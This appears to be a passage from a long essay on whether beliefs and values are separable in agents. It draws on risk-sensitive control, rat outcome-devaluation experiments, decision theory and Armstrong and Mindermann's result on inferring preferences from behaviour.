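This is still much stronger than Conant and Ashby's theorem, under which a doorstop counted as a model of the wind. The extracted model can predict what will happen after any sequence of actions, as Kennaway required of a model. But the theorem by Richens and colleagues does not show how the agent is organised. They say that it shows neither that the agent uses the model for planning nor what the agent knows in any deeper sense. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without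 having any part that stood for the button's reliability. If the button became less reliable, someone would have to rewrite entries throughout the table.

Cifuentes points out that such a table would be impractical, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. An agent of reasonable size has to reuse what it knows for different goals. This gives some support to the prediction from Wei Dai's thread that beliefs separate from values where a system uses the same information for many goals, although the argument is about practicality and is not part of the proof.

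### When the estimate depends on the cost

The separation principle can fail even for a perfectly designed controller of a linear plant with Gaussian noise. The raft's controller minimises the average cost, so an uncertain cost is no worse than a certain one with the same average. A *risk-sensitive* controller instead minimises the average of

e^(θC/2),

where C is the total cost and θ is a positive number. Because the exponential grows so quickly, one disastrous outcome counts for more than several mildly bad ones. David Jacobson introduced this kind of control in 1973 for plants whose state the controller can observe exactly, and Peter Whittle extended it to noisy measurements in 1981. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) explains its appeal for engineers, which is that it can protect a machine against a sudden disturbance such as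 a kick.

Suppose the raft can make only one more move. The controller's best estimate of its position is 6 metres, with an error variance of 1, and the cost will be (x + u)² + Ru². An ordinary controller chooses u = −6/(1 + R). Averaging the exponential over the possible positions shows that a risk-sensitive controller should minimise

(6 + u)²/(1 − θ) + Ru²,

which gives u = −6/(1 + R(1 − θ)). With θ = 0.5, the results are as follows.

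| Action cost R | Ordinary movement | Risk-sensitive movement | Estimate that would make an ordinary controller do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −4 | 8 |
| 4 | −1.2 | −2 | 10 |

If the position were known exactly, the two controllers would make the same movement. So the quality of the sensor now affects how strongly the controller acts on a given estimate, which the separation principle rules out. The controller behaves as though the raft were further away than its evidence suggests, and how much further depends on the price of fuel. (If θ were 1 or more, the average would be infinite whatever the controller did, so engineers can use this method only with small enough values of θ.)

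For a single move, we could still say that this controller has an ordinary belief, "6 metres, give or take 1", and a cautious way of acting on it. Over many moves, the controller also has to consider the costs it has already incurred, which are uncertain because it never knew exactly where the raft was. A new error multiplies e^(θC/2) by some factor, so it adds more when C is already large. The controller should therefore give extra weight to the possibility that the raft has been far from its point, and this changes its estimate of where the raft is now.

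If q is the weight on x² in the cost, the equation for the variance P becomes

P = 1 + 1/(1/P + 1/V − θq).

The filter now depends on the goal, which is represented by q. With V = 1 and θ = 0.1, the filter's weight on a new reading, P/(P + V), is 0.625 when q is 1 and 0.633 when q is 2. The effect is small in this example, but in an ordinary Kalman filter the weight would be 0.618 for both values of q.

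*iRiSC* (2021) explains that Whittle combined the cost and the improbability of the noise into a single quantity, which he called *stress*, and proved a modified principle about the order in which a designer can optimise its parts. In effect, the designer can deal with the past and the future separately, then combine them to find the estimate on which to act. But a single calculation working back from the end, which is enough to find an ordinary controller's gains, still doesn't give the best action.

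A risk-sensitive controller does, however, fit the expected utility formula Wei Dai began with. We can give every possible history of the raft a probability and a utility of −e^(θC/2), neither of which depends on the other, so beliefs and values are as separate as the formula requires. A controller that stored the probability of every history could also keep them separate inside, but it would need far more memory than one that stores a single estimate for choosing its next move. In the smaller controller, the estimate depends on the goal. If the owner decides that staying close to the point matters twice as much, the stored position has to change, even though the raft hasn't moved and no new reading has arrived.

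## A rat whose reward has been devalued

The argument about the dog and the hot poker in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* began when a commenter said that animals change their values all the time through *operant conditioning*, which is learning from the consequences of one's actions. Tim Tyler replied that the dog's values are the ones evolution gave it, such as food, sex, warmth and freedom from pain, and that only its beliefs had changed. He argued that a description in which values change frequently draws the line between values and beliefs in the wrong place.

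SilasBarta thought the jab just weakens the connections that lead to barking. He objected that Tyler's version requires the dog to keep a concept of the jab in memory indefinitely. His own version has only synaptic weights, the strengths of the connections between nerve cells, and no weight stands for "barking brings pain" rather than "barking is bad". Tyler answered that a utility model only has to behave as the animal does, and that nobody expects to find a utility function by dissecting an animal.

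But the two accounts predict different behaviour in at least one situation. Suppose a vet numbs the dog's skin for a week, and the dog discovers, while it has no reason to bark, that hot things no longer hurt. If it stopped barking because barking brings a jab and jabs hurt, it should start again at once. If the jab only weakened a connection, the dog should go on barking less until it has barked several times without pain.

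### Making the food unpleasant

Psychologists have done a similar experiment with rats, using a reward instead of a punishment. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food. The rats also received a second kind whether or not they pressed. Adams and Dickinson then gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods by pairing that food with illness. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced any food.

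| | Experimental group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Food that pressing brought | A | A |
| Food that came anyway | B | B |
| Food paired with illness | A | B |
| Pressing in the test, without food | less | more |

Both experiments had the same result. Later tests confirmed that the two groups had aversions of similar strength. Every rat had eaten both foods and become ill after one of them, so neither general sickness nor a dislike of the experimental chamber can explain the difference.

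It also matters that the test involved no food. If pressing had still produced food, the rats in the experimental group could have tasted it, disliked it and pressed less for that reason, just as the jab may have weakened the dog's barking. Without food, nothing in the test would have weakened the connection between seeing the lever and pressing it more in one group than in the other.

According to De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, to press less in such a test a rat must know that pressing brings this particular food, be able to evaluate the food in light of its present needs, and use that evaluation to decide whether to press. The rat learned about the lever while the food was still good, and it learned that the food was bad without pressing for it, so it has to combine the two pieces of knowledge. What it learned about the lever is false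 during the test, because pressing no longer produces food.

Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*, and they call behaviour that changes with the value of its outcome *goal-directed*. It resembles telling the raft's controller that fuel is now free, because in both cases the experimenter changes the goal and tests whether the system uses what it has already stored.

### Tasting the food again

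Tyler could still describe the result without any change in values. On that description, the rat has always wanted to avoid illness and has now learned that this food causes it, so the aversion would be another belief.

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes experiments that tested this idea. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session, then were injected with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. If a rat only had to learn that sugar signals illness, this one pairing should have been enough to make it press less. But the rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar again before the test. This suggests that a rat has to taste the sugar again to discover that it now dislikes the taste. Balleine and Dickinson called this discovery *incentive learning*.

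The psychologist Robert Rescorla got a different result. His rats pressed a lever for one reward and pulled a chain for another. After a single pairing of one reward with illness, they worked less for that reward without having tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues noticed that in the earlier experiments a rat had to press the lever and then push a panel to reach the sugar, whereas Rescorla's rats had no panel to push. Perhaps rats need to taste the food again only for actions that come earlier in the sequence.

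To check this, they trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half did the reverse. After one session with sugar solution as the reward, eight rats received the injection immediately and eight six hours later, too late to associate the illness with the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, and half of them then tasted the sugar again while the rest had water. Tasting the sugar reduced the first action and made no difference to the second.

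These groups were small, but the results agree with an earlier experiment that devalued food by letting rats eat their fill. The results suggest that a rat stores a value for the sugar, that this value governs the earlier action, and that tasting the sugar can change the value without changing what the rat knows about the lever and the chain.

This counts against Tyler's description. One commenter in the thread distinguished *terminal values*, which an agent has for their own sake, from *instrumental values*, which at least begin as beliefs about what serves the terminal ones. Tyler could say that the rat's terminal values stay fixed and that the value of sugar is instrumental. But if the value of sugar were a belief about how to avoid illness, it should change as soon as the rat connects sugar with illness. The rats did the second action less, so they had made some such connection, yet the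 first action didn't change until they tasted the sugar.

### Habits

In 1982 Adams reported that rats with much more practice at the lever did not press less after he devalued the food. Psychologists call this behaviour *habit*. The usual explanation is that practice strengthens a direct link between stimulus and response, so the lever prompts a press whatever the food is now worth.

This is the kind of connection SilasBarta imagined in the dog. It strengthened because pressing brought food and the food was good, but it contains no separate record of either fact. Belief and value are mixed again, much as they are in the bacterium's signal, which describes and directs at once. Tyler was right that the rat has separate beliefs and values after moderate training, but wrong that its values stay fixed. SilasBarta's account fits the same rat after extensive training.

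Whether a rat forms a habit depends on how it is trained as well as how much it practices. Rats that can choose between two responses during training remain goal-directed even after extensive practice. Habits form more readily when food becomes available only after a certain time, so that pressing faster brings little extra food. One explanation is that a rat needs to keep experiencing the difference between pressing and not pressing to stay goal-directed, and a rat that presses constantly never finds out what happens when it doesn't press.

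A rat that goes on pressing for devalued food doesn't necessarily have a strong habit. As de Wit and colleagues point out, its goal-directed control may be weak instead. A simple model shows why the test cannot tell these apart. Let the tendency to press be

w + pv,

where w is the strength of the habit, p is how strongly the rat associates pressing with the food, and v is the food's current value. Suppose devaluation reduces v from 1 to 0. If w is 1 and p is 3, the tendency falls from 4 to 1, so a quarter of it remains. If the habit is stronger, with w at 3, half remains. But half also remains if w stays at 1 and p is only 1, because the rat has a poorer grasp of what the lever does.

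There is some evidence of this second kind of failure in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In one study, their performance on a devaluation test was related to how well they knew which response brought which outcome, but not to how well they knew which response went with which stimulus.

De Wit and colleagues report that lesion experiments, in which researchers damage part of a rat's brain and see which abilities it loses, support the existence of separate systems for goal-directed action and habit. Brain scans of people suggest a similar division. People with stronger estimated connections between the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, did better on a devaluation test. Those with stronger connections between the posterior putamen, which lies near the caudate, and the premotor cortex did worse. The scans show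 only correlations. The division is also between two ways of controlling action, so it doesn't by itself show that beliefs and values depend on different circuits.

### Trying to produce habits in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported producing habits in people by overtraining them. Their participants pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. People trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for that snack than people trained for one day. De Wit and colleagues tried to find the same effect in five experiments between 2011 and 2016.

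| What people worked for | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Pictures of coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| M&Ms and Fritos | 64 | 1,897 presses on average | 8,642 presses on average |
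| M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | 2,105 presses on average | 11,407 presses on average |

None of the five experiments showed that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. The last two followed Tricomi's procedure closely. The first was nearly the same as the experiment with the numbed dog. People pressed a foot pedal to prevent a shock to one wrist or the other, then the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one side. Responses to the signal for that side fell by 74 per cent, while responses to the other fell by 2 per cent. Extra training did not significantly change this gap.

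Despite these failures, repetition may still produce habits in people. A diary study found that a new everyday habit took an average of 66 days to form, far longer than any of these experiments lasted. In a field experiment, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more there than people with weaker habits, even when the popcorn was stale, but they didn't eat more in a meeting room. Longer training may also have strengthened the links between signals and responses, but healthy people may be able to override them easily. De Wit and colleagues suggest that Tricomi's participants may have found this harder because they were lying in a noisy brain scanner.

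Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, ran a version of the experiment on people's phones. Participants could open a game whenever they liked to search for gold, which was worth real money. One group on the third day, and two others on the tenth, got a message saying that their warehouse was full and they could keep no more gold that day. Each visit still had a small cost. According to the statistical model, visits fell by about 88 per cent after short training but by only 77 and 72 per cent in the two groups with longer training.

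This is the expected effect of overtraining, but it depends on the measure. Gera and colleagues also scored each person on how far they adapted to the full warehouse, with 1 meaning complete adaptation. The averages were almost the same, at 0.47 after short training and 0.45 after long training. Further analysis suggested that the people with long training fell into two groups, one habitual and one goal-directed.

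A newer task, described in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), produces inflexible responses in about an hour. In the first version, the researchers had to exclude about half the participants. Adding a weak penalty for wrong responses reduced exclusions to about 30 per cent but made the effect of overtraining slightly less reliable. Nobody had yet checked whether the task predicts people's habits in everyday life. The evidence that repetition turns goal-directed action into habit is therefore much weaker for people than for rats.

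### Why evolution might separate beliefs from values

Tyler thought that evolution would keep beliefs and values separate because an animal that confused them might revise its values along with its beliefs, and so lose the desires that helped its ancestors reproduce. This could explain why a rat always dislikes being ill, but not why its liking for a particular food changes so easily.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny gave a more detailed account in his 2003 book *Thought in a Hostile World*. *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett 2015) summarises and criticises that account. Sterelny starts with *detection systems*, which link one cue to one response. A cockroach, for example, runs away when it feels a gust of air. Such systems need few resources, but other animals can exploit them. Some predators attract fireflies by copying the flashes of potential mates.

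An animal can protect itself by using several cues. Reed warblers judge whether an egg in their nest is a cuckoo's by its size, colour and shape, by when it appeared, and by whether they have recently seen a cuckoo nearby. An animal can also respond to the same thing in different ways. It may flee from a predator, approach it or just watch it. Sterelny uses the term *decoupled representation* for a state that combines many cues and has no fixed response, and he considers such states belief-like. His account and the theorem about agents with varied goals both fit the prediction from Wei Dai's thread that beliefs separate from values where an animal uses the same information for many ends.

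Sterelny did not think desires evolved for the same reason. Unlike a cuckoo, which gains by deceiving a warbler, the parts of the warbler's own body gain nothing by deceiving one another, so natural selection should make internal signals such as thirst reliable. An animal with reliable internal signals can manage with a set of *drives* in a fixed order of priority. *Preferences*, which represent states of the outside world as goals, become useful when an animal has many possible actions or faces new needs, because it can learn and rank them. Sterelny was confident only that humans and their close extinct relatives had preferences, and he thought preferences had not completely replaced drives even in humans.

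Spurrett replies that internal signals have limited reliability, and that an animal with belief-like states would benefit anyway from tracking the value of different outcomes. The experiments with rats support him. Even if nausea is a reliable sign of illness, it doesn't indicate which food was responsible. A thirsty rat cannot tell from its thirst that sugar solution has become worse than water, so it has to learn the value of each separately.

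Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, also criticises Sterelny's account of beliefs. A vervet monkey that sees a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight or become more alert. Sterelny treats these as different responses to one representation. Papineau objects that the monkey may have separate representations of a nearby eagle and a distant one, each with its own fixed response. He suggests instead calling a representation decoupled if it leads to different actions when the animal has different *motivations*. An animal that sees a fruit tree might lie in its shade when hot and climb it when hungry. A frog would probably fail this test, because it uses different visual information for catching prey and for avoiding obstacles.

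A rat would pass if it had learned to respond to a bell by pressing a lever for food when hungry and pulling a chain for water when thirsty. Sterelny suggested that decoupled representations might have appeared only when great apes began to keep track of each other's mental states, but by Papineau's definition they are probably much older. Christensen critically assesses Sterelny's theory in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*. According to Walmsley (2022), who defends Sterelny, Christensen argues that the most complex kind of control system in Sterelny's scheme is as old as the nervous system.

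Sterelny responded to the evidence from Dickinson's rats by suggesting that they might have many specific drives, and might have learned responses that depend on whether the relevant drive is present. The devaluation results would then require no reasoning about means and ends. Papineau accepts this explanation, but points out that rats must still learn which outcome each response produces, and that this is enough for decoupling. Papineau's criterion suits SilasBarta's question better than Sterelny's criterion does, because it directly tests whether an animal can use the same information when it wants different things.

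Papineau also doubts that drives and preferences are as distinct as Sterelny supposed. If an animal regularly passes a landmark on its way to food, it comes to value reaching the landmark, and will learn new behaviour to get there even when no food follows. Ordinary conditioning can therefore give an animal new wants, which was supposed to be one of the advantages of preferences over drives.

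## A human being

SilasBarta assumed that beliefs and values have become separate by the time his path reaches a human being. In everyday life they often have. If a friend won't come to a party, you can ask whether she expects it to be dull or would rather stay home however good it is, and you can change her expectations without changing how much she likes staying home. People should be the easiest case in the series because, unlike rats, they can answer such questions. But there are mathematical and psychological reasons to doubt that even their beliefs and values are cleanly separate.

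### One ranking, many splits

Nesov's remark that two mixed probability functions can represent the same preferences goes back to a theorem from the 1960s. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved it for a version of expected utility theory developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) explains that in this theory a person ranks propositions such as "I have a swim with friends". The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The swim might bring on cramp, and the cramp might or might not lead to drowning. The theory has no final outcomes whose value is independent of what else might happen, so every value depends partly on beliefs.

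Let P be the probability of a proposition and V its value. Bolker showed that if P and V fit a person's ranking, so do

P′ = P(cV + d) and V′ = (aV + b)/(cV + d),

provided that the constants meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be positive, or the ranking could turn upside down. Second, cV + d must be positive for every proposition she ranks, so that no probability falls to zero or below. Third, cV + d must equal 1 for the proposition that is bound to be true, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

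Suppose a woman is waiting to hear about a job. She thinks an offer and a rejection are equally likely, and values them at +1 and −1. With a = d = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.5, we get the following.

| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gets the job | 0.5 | +1 | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| She doesn't get it | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| One or the other | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

(Bolker's theorem requires propositions that divide endlessly into more specific ones, but the formulas work the same way here.) Both descriptions rank an offer first, not knowing second and a rejection last. In the first, she thinks an offer and a rejection are equally likely. In the second, she is optimistic, but a rejection would hurt three times as much as an offer would please her. If c is −0.5 instead, she is pessimistic and thinks she has a one in four chance of getting the job. Here c can have any value between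 −1 and 1, so the probability she gives to getting the job can be anything between 0 and 1.

Nesov's version makes the mixing easier to see. If we rescale her values to 1.5 for an offer and 0.5 for a rejection, multiplying each by its probability of 0.5 gives 0.75 and 0.25. These add up to 1, so they form a second probability function, Q, and the value of any proposition is Q/P. Q is also the P′ in the table. Under the second description, her belief in each outcome is therefore her belief multiplied by her value under the first.

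The two probability functions can even differ on which outcome is more likely. If an offer has probability 0.4 and value 1.5, and a rejection has probability 0.6 and value −1, the same constants change the probability of an offer to 0.7 and of a rejection to 0.3.

Abram Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* applies the result to a choice between two paths. In one world, the left path leads to a rich city (+1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In the other, the left path leads to a swamp (−0.5) and the right path to a pleasant village (+0.5). The traveller thinks the two worlds are equally likely and has no idea yet which way she will go. Going left is worth 0.25 and going right −0.25. After the transformation in the table, the two choices are worth about 0.22 and −0.29, so she still goes left. But she now gives the world with the city a probability of 0.67 if she goes left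 and 0.29 if she goes right, as though her choice were evidence about which world she is in.

One commenter on Demski's post suggested a reason to reject the second description, roughly that turning left doesn't move a city. If the traveller thinks the two worlds are equally likely whichever way she goes, that limits which probabilities could be hers. This seems right, but it relies on knowing something about her beliefs that we did not learn from her preferences. Watching her learn doesn't help either, because when she gets new evidence we can update P and P′ by the same rule, and they will still give the same ranking.

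### What would settle the split

Broome explains that other theories determine probabilities more precisely because they require people to rank more things. In the statistician Leonard Savage's theory, a person must have preferences about invented gambles, such as one in which tomorrow will be fine if a coin lands heads. A coin cannot affect the weather, so she has to rank something she believes couldn't happen. Some of the gambles even contradict themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that if one of the outcomes is "I drink lemonade in hot weather", Savage's theory needs an option that produces this outcome when the weather is cold.

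Savage must also assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state of the world. Suppose someone doesn't mind whether she wins £10 if it rains tomorrow or £10 if it stays dry. We would normally infer that she thinks rain is 50 per cent likely. But if £10 is worth twice as much to her in the rain, because she will want a taxi, she must think the chance of rain is one in three.

Bolker's result does give a unique probability function if a person's values have no upper or lower limit. Then cV + d can stay positive only if c is zero, and P cannot change. But Broome notes that nobody has given an intuitive account of what makes preferences unbounded, so unboundedness can hardly explain why the difference between our own beliefs and values seems obvious to us.

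A simpler solution is to use evidence about beliefs as well as preferences. The philosopher James Joyce recommends adding a person's judgements about which of two propositions is more likely, and thinks it right that preferences alone don't determine her beliefs. Richard Bradley gets a unique answer by letting her also rank conditional propositions, such as "if it rains, the match is off". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have often resisted solutions like Joyce's because they consider preferences the only attitude that behaviour directly reveals.

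Joyce's solution suits human beings, who spend much of their time telling each other what they think is likely. A participant in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* suggested that this is why we separate beliefs from values. If a farmer and someone about to get married start from the same probabilities and differ only in their values, one can tell the other that rain is 70 per cent likely, and the other can use the number without going through the evidence again. The job applicant's P′ would be useless for this, because it contains her hopes. The suggestion is speculative, but it extends the earlier prediction that the separation appears where the same information serves many ends, which among people can belong to different individuals.

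### Values and mistakes

So far the people in the examples have been perfectly consistent. Real people forget things, plan badly and give in to temptation, so an observer also has to decide which of their actions are mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem because some researchers hope that AI systems will learn what people want by watching them. They divide a person into a *reward function*, which represents her values, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skills, biases and false beliefs, so this isn't quite the division between beliefs and values. They show that even an observer who knew exactly what she would do in every situation couldn't infer her reward function from this alone, because for any behaviour and any reward function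 there is a planner that connects them. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour.

Consider a man who always takes the quickest way home from work. All these descriptions fit him equally well.

| What he wants | How he plans |
|---|---|
| To be at home | Well |
| Nothing at all | He would walk this way whatever he wanted |
| To take each step exactly as he takes it | He does whatever pays best at that moment |
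| To stay away from home for as long as possible | He always chooses the worst means |

The third row is Tyler's all-purpose utility function again. The fourth puts a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner, and the two signs cancel. An observer could tell the raft's two controllers apart by changing the price of fuel, but watching the man in more situations doesn't help, because the first and last rows give the same behavior in all of them. This uncertainty matters to anyone who wants to help him, because whatever the helper does, under some possible set of values the resulting loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

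Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. From any such pair that fits a person, we can calculate her behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But the second and third rows contain little besides the behaviour, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. In a talk about the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to make people out to be fully rational, with every decision they ever make the best one available. The fourth row is nearly as simple as the first, because it adds only the two minus signs. (All this assumes a computer language in which such operations are short.)

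Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that any description we would find reasonable is more complicated than the silly ones, though they did not prove this. A reasonable description has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full description would have to give the size of this bias and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

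One reply is that the shortest description of a person's behavior may be one that says what she wants and how she plans. A search for simple explanations would then find the reasonable description first and have to build the silly ones from it. This could be true, since it is only a conjecture that reasonable descriptions are complicated. But even then, they would only be about as simple as the others. The two minus signs might make the reversed description a few bits longer, and by the usual rule each extra bit halves its initial probability. An advantage that small also depends on the choice of computer language, and seems a poor reason to be sure that the man wants to go home.

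Another reply is that the argument proves too much. We can disguise a theory of physics in the same way, by reversing two of its parts so that the changes cancel, yet physicists still rely on simplicity. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* discusses such a pair of theories. No data could distinguish them, but this is harmless in practice because both give the right predictions. The reversed description of the man is also harmless to someone who only wants to predict where he will be at six o'clock. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes prediction, which was Dennett's purpose, from working out what people want in order to satisfy it. Someone offering the man a lift, for example, has to know whether he would be pleased to get home sooner.

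The most natural reply is that people judge each other's wants all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about values and rationality, which they could not have learned from observation alone. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) gives an example that most of us would never think to state: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and this is not a good thing. Other assumptions settle conflicts within a person, for instance by ranking her moral values above her tastes. But the agreement has limits. In one comparison, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people describe even their own values differently when the questions come in a different order.

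The experiments with devalued food also relied on a normative assumption, that pairing a food with illness makes it worse for a rat. Without that assumption, we could describe the rat as enjoying nausea and being consistently bad at getting it. That we could do so is no reason to take the description seriously, and it doesn't undermine the finding that what a rat knows about the lever and how it responds to the sugar can change separately. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is mainly a problem for inferring a person's values from her behaviour alone. It doesn't show that her brain fails to keep her values separate from her other states.

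### Doubts from psychology

A commenter in Wei Dai's thread suspected that rationalists who carefully distinguish beliefs from values had assumed that everybody does. He expected that ordinary people, if asked, would have no idea whether the utility of an outcome or its probability had mattered more in a decision. But people can use a distinction they can't describe, as they do with most of their language's grammar.

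In 1981 the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that talk of beliefs and desires belongs to a theory, "folk psychology", that is probably false. He objected that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness or learning, has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and doesn't fit what we know about the brain. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, but concluded that phlogiston didn't exist when they understood oxygen. Churchland thought neuroscientists might come to the same conclusion about beliefs.

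The first two complaints are not very damaging. A theory of what people do when awake can be true without explaining sleep, and a theory may stay the same because it works. If a friend says on the phone that she will meet you at the station at three on Friday, you can predict where her body will be several days later, which no neuroscientist could do by examining her brain.

Churchland's complaint about the brain is more serious. The experiments with rats partly answer it, because they support the separation between facts and values that folk psychology would lead us to expect. But Churchland was also attacking the idea that a belief is an attitude to something like a sentence, and the experiments don't support that idea. Someone could therefore agree with him that the brain contains nothing quite like a belief that the train leaves at three, and still hold that it stores facts and values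 separately.

*Motivated reasoning* threatens the separation between beliefs and values more directly, because what people want affects what they believe. In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez asked people to test their own saliva with a strip of paper, supposedly to detect an enzyme deficiency. The paper never changed colour. The psychologists had told some people that no change meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Those who got the bad news took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

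These people may have been reasoning quite well. Someone who feels healthy has grounds for doubting a test that says she isn't, and it makes sense to check a bad result that would require treatment. Her values would then affect only how much evidence she collects, much as a navigator takes more bearings near rocks. Her beliefs and values stop being separate only if she also gives the same evidence less weight because she dislikes the conclusion it supports. The risk-sensitive controller's estimate similarly changed with the cost, although it shifted towards bad possibilities, while a wishful thinker's shifts towards good ones.

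The job applicant's second description also looks like wishful thinking, since P′ is higher than P for the good outcome. From her choices alone, we couldn't tell a wishful thinker who dreads rejection from someone with an open mind, but we could compare what she says about her chances with how often such applications succeed. Even wishful thinkers usually keep much of the separation between what they want and what they expect. For example, most people who badly want to win the lottery don't expect to.

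The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes cases in which it seems neither right nor wrong to say that a person believes something. In one, Juliet, a white American professor, sincerely maintains that all races are equally intelligent and can defend this view with good evidence. Yet black students have to do more than others to convince her they are bright, and she is surprised when one makes an excellent comment. On Schwitzgebel's account, to believe something is to have many tendencies to say, do, feel and expect certain things. Juliet has about half of the tendencies that make up a belief in equality, so whether she has that belief is a borderline question, like whether a man with some hair is bald.

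Gendler's distinction between belief and alief gives a tidier answer, that Juliet believes in equality but has an alief that conflicts with it. This seems to fit a single flinch or slip better than it fits Juliet, whose reactions also affect the grades she expects students to get and whom she would trust with a difficult problem. In any case, Schwitzgebel's examples show that a person who can reason, talk and examine her own mind may still have no definite belief on a question to put on one side of the division between beliefs and values. They do not show that beliefs are mixed with values.

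### People as hierarchies of controllers

If the division is this untidy in people, they may not be so different from thermostats. William Powers, an American engineer, developed this idea into a general theory of behaviour, *perceptual control theory*, in a 1973 book. According to Powers, people act to keep what they perceive close to internal *reference levels*, as a thermostat keeps its reading close to its set point. In his view, they don't respond to stimuli or plan their movements in advance.

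The controllers form a hierarchy in which each higher one acts by adjusting the reference levels of those below. A driver who wants to get to work may need to be in the left-hand lane. Her controller for lane position sets the target angle of the steering wheel, and the controller for that angle sets the target tensions in her arms. Only the lowest controllers act on muscles. The highest have reference levels for things like being an honest person.

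Powers's theory keeps beliefs and values separate at every level, because each controller has a perception and a reference level, with opposite directions of fit. But below the top level, the reference levels depend partly on what the driver perceives. When a gust of wind pushes the car to the right, she sees it drift, and the reference level for the steering wheel changes. The "value" in a lower controller is therefore the result of comparing a "belief" with a "value" in the one above.

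The best evidence for the theory comes from tracking tasks. A person moves a handle to keep a cursor on a target while a computer adds a smooth, random disturbance to the cursor's position. She sees only the combined effect of the handle and the disturbance, but her hand movements are almost a mirror image of the disturbance. A very simple controller, which moves the handle at a speed proportional to the cursor's distance from the target, reproduces her movements with correlations often above 0.95.

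This is good evidence that people use feedback, and it is hard to explain by a fixed list of responses to stimuli. It is weaker evidence of how they use feedback, because any mechanism that does the task well must move the handle in nearly the same way. Suppose two different mechanisms each leave the cursor with only 1 per cent of the disturbance's variance, and their remaining errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the disturbance. Their handle movements will still have a correlation of 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Straub and Rothkopf accounted for a similar task with a Kalman filter and a penalty for effort. Their model includes an estimate of a kind that Powers's simple loops do not use. It is also much harder to test whether a person has a controller for honesty than whether they have one for a cursor.

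Slime Mold Time Mold, a pseudonymous science blog, revived the approach in 2025 in a fourteen-post series, *The Mind in the Wheel*. The series describes the mind as a set of "governors", each regulating one need, such as food, warmth or company. Emotions are the governors' error signals, and happiness comes from correcting an error. The governors vote on what to do next, so the brain needs no single measure of reward or value.

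Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain in order to make future AI safer, agreed that feedback is real and that working out people's innate drives is important. But he saw no reason to expect one grand theory of the brain. The shoulder has a ball-and-socket joint and the kidney filters blood, and nobody looks for a principle that covers both. Even hunger fits the scheme only loosely. Certain cells in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, respond to hormones from the stomach, gut and body fat. They affect appetite, but also pain tolerance and how much heat the body produces. Byrnes counts this as feedback, but he can't find a clear set point in it, or a part that compares a reading with a set point. He also objected that emotions don't behave like error signals, since an angry person often looks for further reasons to be angry.

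Two of his smaller objections bear directly on beliefs and values. People sometimes drink less before a long journey so that they won't need a toilet later. The bladder's governor has no error to correct at that moment, so it is unclear why it would vote for anything. People also know many things, such as how to spell, that belong to no particular governor.

A supporter of the theory could answer that governors learn to respond to errors they predict. That would explain the drink, but each governor would then need predictions about the journey. The facts that it will take four hours and that the train has no buffet matter for thirst, hunger and boredom, so it would be wasteful for each governor to learn them separately. Once several governors share a store of such facts, the system has something that can be true or false regardless of any governor's target, and that is most of what we mean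 by a belief. Byrnes's own account has this form. One part of the brain learns about the world and proposes plans, while older parts, including the hypothalamus, supply the innate drives that help determine whether a plan is attractive.

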